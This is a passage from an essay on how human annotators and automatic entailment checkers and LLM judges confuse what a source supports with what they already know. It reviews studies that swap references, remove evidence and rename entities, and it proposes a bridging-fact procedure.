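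However, the definition is too broad because it omits the background-alone condition. E contains anything annotators can find on a reliable website, including the number of times Nicklaus won the Masters. "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" is also out-dependent relative to the report about the minister, and would be even relative to a recipe. The label therefore covers both inferences that use the document and true additions unrelated to it.

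The pages that annotators cite can help a reviewer tell whether background knowledge connects the source to the claim or replaces the source. For the green jacket, the annotators cited the Wikipedia article on Augusta National, the club that hosts the Masters, to explain what the jacket means. That page supplies only a bridging fact, and the number of jackets comes from the news article. If they had cited a biography listing all of Nicklaus's victories, the news article might have contributed nothing.

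### Mistakes or different readers

If disagreements are mostly mistakes, dataset makers should remove them by training annotators better or by having them discuss their labels. The best recent evidence that they are mostly mistakes comes from *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), a study of four collections in which people had given each summary a single label. A summary should count as faithful only if all of its sentences are, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators accept summaries that are mostly right.

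They had five language models judge every sentence separately, then scored each summary by either the minimum or the average of a model's verdicts. With the minimum, a summary fails if any sentence fails. The average gives partial credit, so a summary with one bad sentence out of three gets 0.67. In two of the collections, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. A person then reviewed a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labeled faithful, and found 61 of them unfaithful.

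One reviewer made these decisions, so some of the 61 may be background facts that another reader would have allowed. But the errors also included wrong names and distorted events, which are mistakes whatever the reader is assumed to know. So at least some of the apparent tolerance for background knowledge is probably inattention.

The opposite view is that datasets should preserve disagreement because it shows how people actually differ. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats variation in labels "not as a flaw but as an inherent feature" of understanding language, and describes background knowledge as informing every stage of an inference. The stable splits that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found, and that Nie and colleagues reproduced with a second panel, support this view.

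A stable split between annotators doesn't show that both sides are right, though. Reproducing the split rules out random carelessness, but not an error that many people share. The students who accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions made such an error, and a new group would probably make it about as often. Near-unanimity, such as that of the 97 annotators who accepted the report that the text never mentioned, doesn't rule out a shared error either.

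Separating the two requires knowing something about the annotators or their reasons. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that uses annotators' group membership to avoid treating systematic differences between groups as noise. For entailment, the relevant groups would be people with different knowledge. If golf fans accept the sentence about the Masters and other people reject it, each label can be right for the group that gave it, as Korman and colleagues' definition implies. If the fans disagree among themselves, knowledge of golf doesn't explain the disagreement.

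VariErr uses annotators' reasons to separate labeling errors from real variation. Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then each judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it. If they still accepted at least one, the label counted as real variation, even if the other annotators had chosen a different label.

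Giving annotators the missing fact and asking them again would show whether they disagree because of background knowledge. Someone who rejected the sentence about Nicklaus may accept it after learning what the green jacket means, and in that case the annotators disagreed only because they knew different things. But someone who doubts that Sir James finds the matter absurd already knows what a nod usually means. Another fact about nodding won't settle that disagreement, which is about how certain an inference has to be.

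## How automatic checkers mix up the source and what they already know

Language models are trained on far more text than any annotator has read, and they retain much of it as parametric knowledge, meaning what a model keeps from training as opposed to what its prompt contains. Removing a fact from a model is harder than giving an annotator a missing one. When a model checks whether a source supports a claim, its parametric knowledge serves as K. This knowledge includes useful bridging facts, but often also the claim itself.

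### Two kinds of checker and two opposite errors

Developers usually build entailment classifiers by taking a language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text and training it further on labeled pairs from collections such as SNLI and MultiNLI. This training includes no explicit rule about what background knowledge the classifier may use, so it can only learn one from the labels. A prompt can give an LLM judge such a rule, but the judge is usually much larger than a classifier, so it also has more outside knowledge that it could apply wrongly.

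Both kinds of checker can use too much background knowledge or too little. Given the report of the minister who flew from Nairobi to Paris, a checker may accept "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" from background knowledge alone, or it may reject "She was in France on Monday" because the report never mentions France.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't measure how often either error happens. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested four older models on claims from the fact-checking collection FEVER and found that they labeled 81 to 87 percent correctly. But supported claims in such collections are nearly always true and refuted ones are nearly always false, so a checker could ignore the evidence, report what it remembers, and still do well. A test that finds the errors needs pairs of claims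 and sources where the source disagrees with the checker's memory.

### Answering without the source

The first warning came in 2018, when Adam Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers on the claims alone, without the sources. On SNLI, their classifier chose the right label about 69 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as a program that always guesses the most common label. It relied mainly on the wording of the claims and little on knowledge of the world. Crowdworkers asked to write something definitely false about a photo often write that somebody is asleep or that nobody is there, so words like "sleeping" and "nobody" reveal the label. A classifier trained on both sources and claims can learn the same shortcut.

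Another shortcut for large language models is to remember whether the claim is true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for this shortcut. They asked each model whether a claim was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the accompanying text with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

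The models predicted entailment for these random texts about twice as often when they had labeled the claim true. GPT-3.5 did so for 41.3 percent of the claims it had labeled true and 18.8 percent of the rest. About one in ten of the random texts entailed the claim by chance, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 22 points.

Relying on memory helps on some pairs and hurts on others. "Google bought YouTube" entails that Google owns YouTube, and a model that only remembers who owns YouTube will get this right. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail that Google bought it, since a company can own a service it built. But Google did buy YouTube, so a model relying on memory may wrongly label this pair as entailment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its memory agreed with the label and 10.8 on pairs where it didn't.

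McKenna and colleagues also tried replacing only the names. "India exports tons of rice" became "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies", which still entails that Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3 percent of the entailments with the original names, 66.5 percent with rare names and 55.3 percent with common ones. So a model that relies on memory also rejects unfamiliar claims that the text plainly supports. These models are long out of date, and their successors are much better at inference, but researchers still use both methods.

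### Judges that overrule the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test on LLM judges that grade answers to questions, in *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026). The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong one. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they changed "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell", an American actor. A judge that follows the reference should now accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

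The reference and the candidate can each be original or swapped, so each question gives four combinations. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 13 judges on 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. The swapped references were drawn at random from other questions.

| Judge | Both original (accept) | Only candidate swapped (reject) | Only reference swapped (reject) | Both swapped (accept) |
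|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.7% | 88.1% | 64.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o rejected almost three quarters of the candidates that matched the swapped reference. Nine of the 13 judges rejected more than 40 percent of them, although the task was little more than comparing two names. Qwen-2.5-72B made the opposite mistake more often, accepting about 35 percent of the candidates that were true but contradicted the reference, and 77 percent of them on science questions.

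GPT-5 is an exception to Lee and colleagues' statement that all the judges became substantially less accurate. Its accuracy, averaged over accepting and rejecting, fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question collections. The versions of Qwen 3 that reason before answering also did much better than most of the other judges on the questions in the table.

Lee and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether swapping the reference was itself enough to make the judges less accurate. They took questions where the answer a judge gave without a reference differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The judges were about as accurate with the swapped reference as with the original, so swapping does no harm when the new reference matches the judge's own answer.

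The control also shows that disagreement alone isn't enough to cause the failure. In these cases the judge disagreed with the *original* reference, but it graded about equally well with both references. This is probably because people and models are often unsure about questions they get wrong, and an unsure judge defers to the reference more easily. The study also found that judges had more trouble with facts that never change than with facts that change quickly, which fits this explanation because a model is less likely to have learned quickly changing facts firmly.

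Some of the resistance is also sensible. A teacher who found "Bing Russell" in an answer key would suspect a misprint. When Lee and colleagues used random wrong references, GPT-4o accepted 26.8 percent of the candidates that matched them, compared with 71.2 percent when the wrong references were plausible. But unlike a teacher, who would tell someone about the misprint, a judge that returns only "incorrect" marks the candidate wrong because of an error in the key.

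### Trusted sources and firm beliefs

The problem also occurs outside short answer keys. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (October 2026) studied models that keep learning from what users tell them, but only after an LLM judge approves each claim. Some claims came with a sentence from a trusted source, and the judge's prompt stated that such sources were correct. The claims included what Metales and Grabenheinrich call legitimate updates, which are well-known facts they gave a new value, as if the world had changed.

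When shown the source, Microsoft's phi4 accepted only 30 percent of the updates and Meta's Llama 3.2 accepted 40 percent. Metales and Grabenheinrich also gave the judges sourced facts about invented people that no model could already know about. Phi4 accepted 99 percent of these, so it must have rejected the updates mostly because of what it had already learned. Llama 3.2 accepted just 65 percent, so its low acceptance of the updates is partly due to general strictness. Both judges are small models and had to answer "true" or "false" rather than "supported" or "not supported". That wording encourages a judge to use what it already knows, even if the rest of the prompt discourages it.

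Sun, Shang and colleagues (June 2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how confident seven models were in their verdicts on claims before showing them any evidence. Each model judged each claim several times from memory, and Sun and colleagues counted it as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. Depending on the model, accurate evidence corrected wrong verdicts 25 to 44 percent of the time when the model had been confident, and 27 to 67 percent of the time when its verdicts had varied.

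These figures measure whether a model's verdicts are true, though, so they would mislead anyone choosing a checker to judge whether a source supports a claim. Sun and colleagues also gave models falsified evidence against correct beliefs, and counted it as a success if the model kept its belief. DeepSeek-V3 kept 71.7 percent of its confident correct verdicts and Llama3-8B kept 30.0 percent, so DeepSeek-V3 ranks far higher. But Llama3-8B was better at judging what the source supports on these claims, because it more often followed the source it was given.

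Their remedy has the same aim. It samples a model's verdict several times with the evidence and several times without. If the verdicts without the evidence are clearly more stable, it discards the evidence and reports the verdict based on the model's background knowledge. That may be reasonable for a fact-checker working with unreliable web pages, but in a tool that checks whether a source supports a claim, it would build in the error that Lee and colleagues found.

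### When judges trust a record too much

LLM judges do not always rely more on their own knowledge than on the prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) found four judges that relied far too much on a document they were given.

Shah and colleagues tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an outdated technical standard. For 48 internet standards, each judge saw the title, date and abstract of the cited standard and of the later one that had replaced it. The researchers had removed every sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In some runs, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements that was missing half its entries. For the 24 standards with a missing entry, the line wrongly described the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge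 caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the third column, "no replacement recorded" was true, but there could still have been a replacement that nobody recorded. The judges seem to have inferred that there was none because they treated the record as complete, an assumption that LoBue and Yates called omniscience.

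A warning restored most of the correct flags, except for Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a later document had updated but not replaced. It had flagged the same number from the texts alone, and none when given the record without a warning. Shah and colleagues suspect that the warned judges went back to ignoring the record rather than learning to weigh it against the texts.

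Judges may have overruled a reference in January but deferred to a record in November partly because the models differ. GPT-5 already followed swapped references almost perfectly. The kind of belief probably matters too. Most models have seen Shere Khan many times in training, but few will have a strong memory of whether a particular internet standard is still current. Where memory is weak, a model can easily follow a claim in the prompt, even against better evidence in the same prompt. A developer therefore can't fix a checker by making it generally more obedient or skeptical.

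### Removing, altering and renaming

Researchers use three main tests to separate the effect of the source from that of background knowledge. The passage that calls *The Grapes of Wrath* "Steinbeck's epic novel" can illustrate all three.

| Change | Source | Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steinbeck's epic novel *The Grapes of Wrath* | Steinbeck wrote *The Grapes of Wrath*. | supported |
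| Remove | (empty) | Steinbeck wrote *The Grapes of Wrath*. | not supported |
| Alter | Hemingway's epic novel *The Grapes of Wrath* | Steinbeck wrote *The Grapes of Wrath*. | contradicted |
| Rename | Karl Huber's epic novel *The Tin Orchard* | Karl Huber wrote *The Tin Orchard*. | supported |

A checker that relies on memory will wrongly keep labeling a claim "supported" when someone removes or alters the source. After the renaming, it may wrongly change the label to "not supported", as GPT-3.5 did with the exports of Sloterdijk.

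Altering a fact in the source is the most direct of these tests, since the source and the checker's background knowledge then support different verdicts. The change has to be believable, or the checker may treat it as a misprint. Testers also need to include claims that match the altered source, such as "Hemingway wrote *The Grapes of Wrath*", because otherwise a checker that rejects every claim would pass.

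As with annotators, renaming works only when the inference doesn't depend on the names. Even then, models can use other shortcuts. McKenna and colleagues found that models were more likely to predict entailment when the verb phrase in the text was rarer than the one in the claim. This is often a good guess, because a specific word like "sprint" entails a general one like "run" and tends to be rarer, but it relies on word frequency rather than on what the text says. The effect became stronger when placeholders such as "location X" replaced the names.

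Renaming has also been tried as a remedy. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) first tried replacing names with their types on pairs where the model's memory suggests the wrong label. For example, "lions eat hay" follows from "lions are fed on hay" but is false. The replacement raised Llama 3's score only from 0.01 to 2.41 on the scale from 0 to 100.

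They did better with a method that uses the bias. They had the model rewrite the text about ten times with other names, so that each version was something the model considers true. Any claim that a true text entails is also true, so the model's memory should now lead it to the right label when the claim follows. Averaging the verdicts on the ten new pairs raised the score to 23.83, which is much better but still poor. The method can't prove entailment, since a text and a claim may both be true for all ten sets of names by coincidence.

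### Taking the evidence away in rounds

The most detailed version of the removal test is the one that Deng and colleagues published in September 2026. A checker receives a claim c and a set of sentences S⁰, and returns a verdict together with the sentences E⁰ that it relied on. The procedure deletes those sentences and asks again:

S¹ = S⁰ \ E⁰, S² = S¹ \ E¹, and so on,

where "\" means "without". They did this for four rounds after the first verdict. They used only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes, so an ideal checker starts with the right verdict and changes to "not enough information" once its evidence is gone.

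Let aᵣ be the share of claims that still get their original correct label in round r. After round 0 this share should fall to zero. Three metrics describe how it falls:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄ / a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4.

Higher values are better for all three, despite the names of the last two. For example, Llama 3.1 8B labeled 83.1 percent of FEVER claims correctly with all the evidence, about 46.7 percent after one deletion, and 26.7 percent after four. Its immediate sensitivity is therefore 1 − 46.7/83.1, or about 44 percent, and its end-state retention is about 68 percent.

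| Checker | Accuracy with all evidence | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| The same Llama with ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| The same Llama with REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

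Deng and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. By the last round, the four off-the-shelf models had kept between 2 and 32 percent of their initial accuracy, and Gemini and Qwen had kept almost none.

The fifth row is more alarming. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on claims with their evidence) produced the most accurate checker in the table, but also the one that depended least on the evidence. It kept 89 percent of its accuracy when every cited sentence was removed. Parametric knowledge may not be the only cause. Deng and colleagues left out the claims that FEVER labels "not enough information", so the checker's training included no examples with that answer.

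Their own method, REAL, supplies the occasion. Each training claim appears twice, once with all its sentences and once without the evidence E* that annotators had marked. The model learns to minimize

−log P(correct label, E* | c, S) − log P(not enough information, no evidence | c, S \ E*).

The first term rewards the model for reaching the right verdict when the right evidence is present, and the second rewards it for no longer reaching that verdict when the evidence is missing.

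This only makes sense if nothing in the remaining sentences supports the claim, and FEVER's annotators had often marked enough evidence without marking all of it. So Deng and colleagues had three other language models look for further supporting sentences, and added those that at least two picked. Without this step, the trained checker was almost as sensitive to missing evidence but worse at finding the evidence in collections it hadn't trained on.

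REAL carried over fairly well to three such collections, on science, climate and COVID-19. Immediate sensitivity was 92 to 96 percent, and by the last round the checker had dropped every verdict.

### What an unchanged verdict proves

Suppose a checker accepts the claim about Steinbeck both with the passage and without it. The second verdict is wrong, because an empty source supports nothing. But this error doesn't show that the checker ignored the passage the first time. It may have used the passage then and relied on memory only when the passage was missing.

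Philosophers of causation call this pattern preemption. Suzy throws a rock that breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have hit it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but her throw still caused the break. Similarly, when the source and the checker's background knowledge are each enough to establish a claim, removing one can't show which of them produced the verdict.

A more ordinary explanation is that some evidence remains in the source after a deletion. Deng and colleagues illustrate persistent verdicts with the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. An encyclopedia article on Queen is likely to mention London and British charts in many places, so a verdict of "supported" can still be right after one deletion. Deng and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule out leftover evidence. It probably explains part of the gap between the first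 round and the last.

A changed verdict doesn't prove careful reading either, because a checker could learn to answer "not enough information" whenever a text has no sentence containing the claim's main words. Such a checker would do well on the ablation metrics.

A checker that relies on what it already knows can wrongly mark a claim as "supported" when the claim is true but absent from the source. If the source does support the claim, how the checker reached that verdict hardly matters to someone who only needs correct verdicts. Developers can test for the error by pairing sources with true statements about the people and places the sources mention, such as the report about the minister with "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya". A checker that accepts this claim has made a mistake, because the report doesn't support it.

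### Too little background knowledge

Researchers have paid much less attention to checkers that reject a claim because the source leaves out an ordinary bridging fact. The evidence is scattered and mostly indirect. In the study of clinical answers, a judge found only partial support for a statement about high-intensity statins because the quote omitted a percentage that any cardiologist would know. Llama 3.2 rejected 35 percent of the sourced facts about invented people, although these needed no bridging fact, so a strict checker can fail even on easy cases.

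REAL labeled 74.9 percent of the climate claims correctly, compared with 84.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, while on the other collections the two differed by about a point at most. The climate collection pairs each claim with isolated sentences from different Wikipedia articles, so a reader has to supply more of the connections. Perhaps a model that learns never to answer from memory also becomes less likely to use memory to make those connections. Deng and colleagues don't report whether the extra errors were verdicts of "not enough information", so this is a guess.

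A direct test would be easy to build. The checker would judge claims that need one bridging fact, such as "She was in France on Monday", each once with the plain source and once with "Paris is in France" added. If the verdict changes from "not supported" to "supported", the checker either lacked the fact or excluded it because it wasn't in the source. Asking the same model separately where Paris is would show which. The same test works for annotators who disagree about the green jacket, and it's cheaper to run on a program.

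The two errors need separate scores. If a developer reports only overall accuracy, a prompt change that stops the checker from accepting ten unsupported claims from memory but makes it reject ten valid inferences will appear to have no effect.

### Telling a checker to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore whether the statements are true, helps a little. When McKenna and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on claims paired with random texts, it predicted entailment for 39.0 percent of the claims it considered true, down from 41.3, and for 17.6 percent of the others, down from 18.8. The instruction made the model slightly less likely to predict entailment for either group, but did not reduce the influence of memory.

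Lee and colleagues had more success when they told GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference. When the swapped references were random, this closed 30 to 40 percent of the accuracy gap between original and swapped references. It made little difference when the swapped references were plausible, but the gap was smaller there already. Metales and Grabenheinrich had already described the source as reliable in their prompt, and phi4 still rejected 70 percent of the updates.

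Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step narrowed the gap for plausible references but, on most of the collections, widened it for random ones. On the science questions, the gap for random references grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which the reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In every case the model openly set the reference aside, so a reader could see why the verdict was wrong. On the question about Mowgli's enemy, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

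If a model followed these instructions more closely, another fault would appear. "Use only the source" forbids using any outside fact, whether it is the capital of Kenya or the location of Paris. Under the rule that allows bridging facts, the instruction should be closer to "Use outside facts to connect the source with the claim, but don't accept a claim that those facts establish without the source." None of these experiments tried such an instruction, so we don't know whether judges can follow it.

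### Asking for the bridging facts

The alternative is to have the checker write down each outside fact it used. A written list lets other people, or other programs, apply the two conditions from the RTE guidelines one at a time. The procedure could go like this:

1. Replace the names in the source and the claim with invented ones, and ask whether the source supports the claim. If it does, accept the claim.
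2. Otherwise, ask for the outside facts that are needed to get from the original source to the claim.
3. Ask whether these facts establish the claim without the source. If they do, reject the claim.
4. Add the facts to the source, replace the names throughout, and ask again whether the text supports the claim.

The first step handles well-known facts that the source states. The Steinbeck example passes at this step, without the checker having to ignore its stored knowledge of who wrote the novel. "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" fails at the third step, because the only fact that would support the claim is the claim itself.

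At the last step, the text for the claim about France might read, "The minister left Arvo on Monday morning and landed in Belmere that evening. Belmere is in Tarland." The claim is now that she was in Tarland on Monday. No model can know this from memory, and the text contains everything needed to infer it. The bridging fact is now in the text and is renamed with the rest of it, which removes the main drawback of renaming.

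Nobody seems to have tested this exact procedure, and a model's account of its own reasons can be unreliable. In the rock band example, when the checker no longer had the sentence that supported its verdict, it cited an unrelated one. Models also differ in how readily they report a problem. Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting that the record and the texts conflict, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude Opus 4.5 for none. In the last step of the procedure, a claim fails if a needed fact isn't on the list, but this step doesn't catch false facts that are on it. Someone has to check the listed facts, because a claim that passes all the other steps may still depend on an error, such as the wrong location for a glacier.

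The insider's rule about Sunday board meetings would also pass every step, because the procedure tests only whether the listed facts are enough. An editor still has to read the list and remove such rules.
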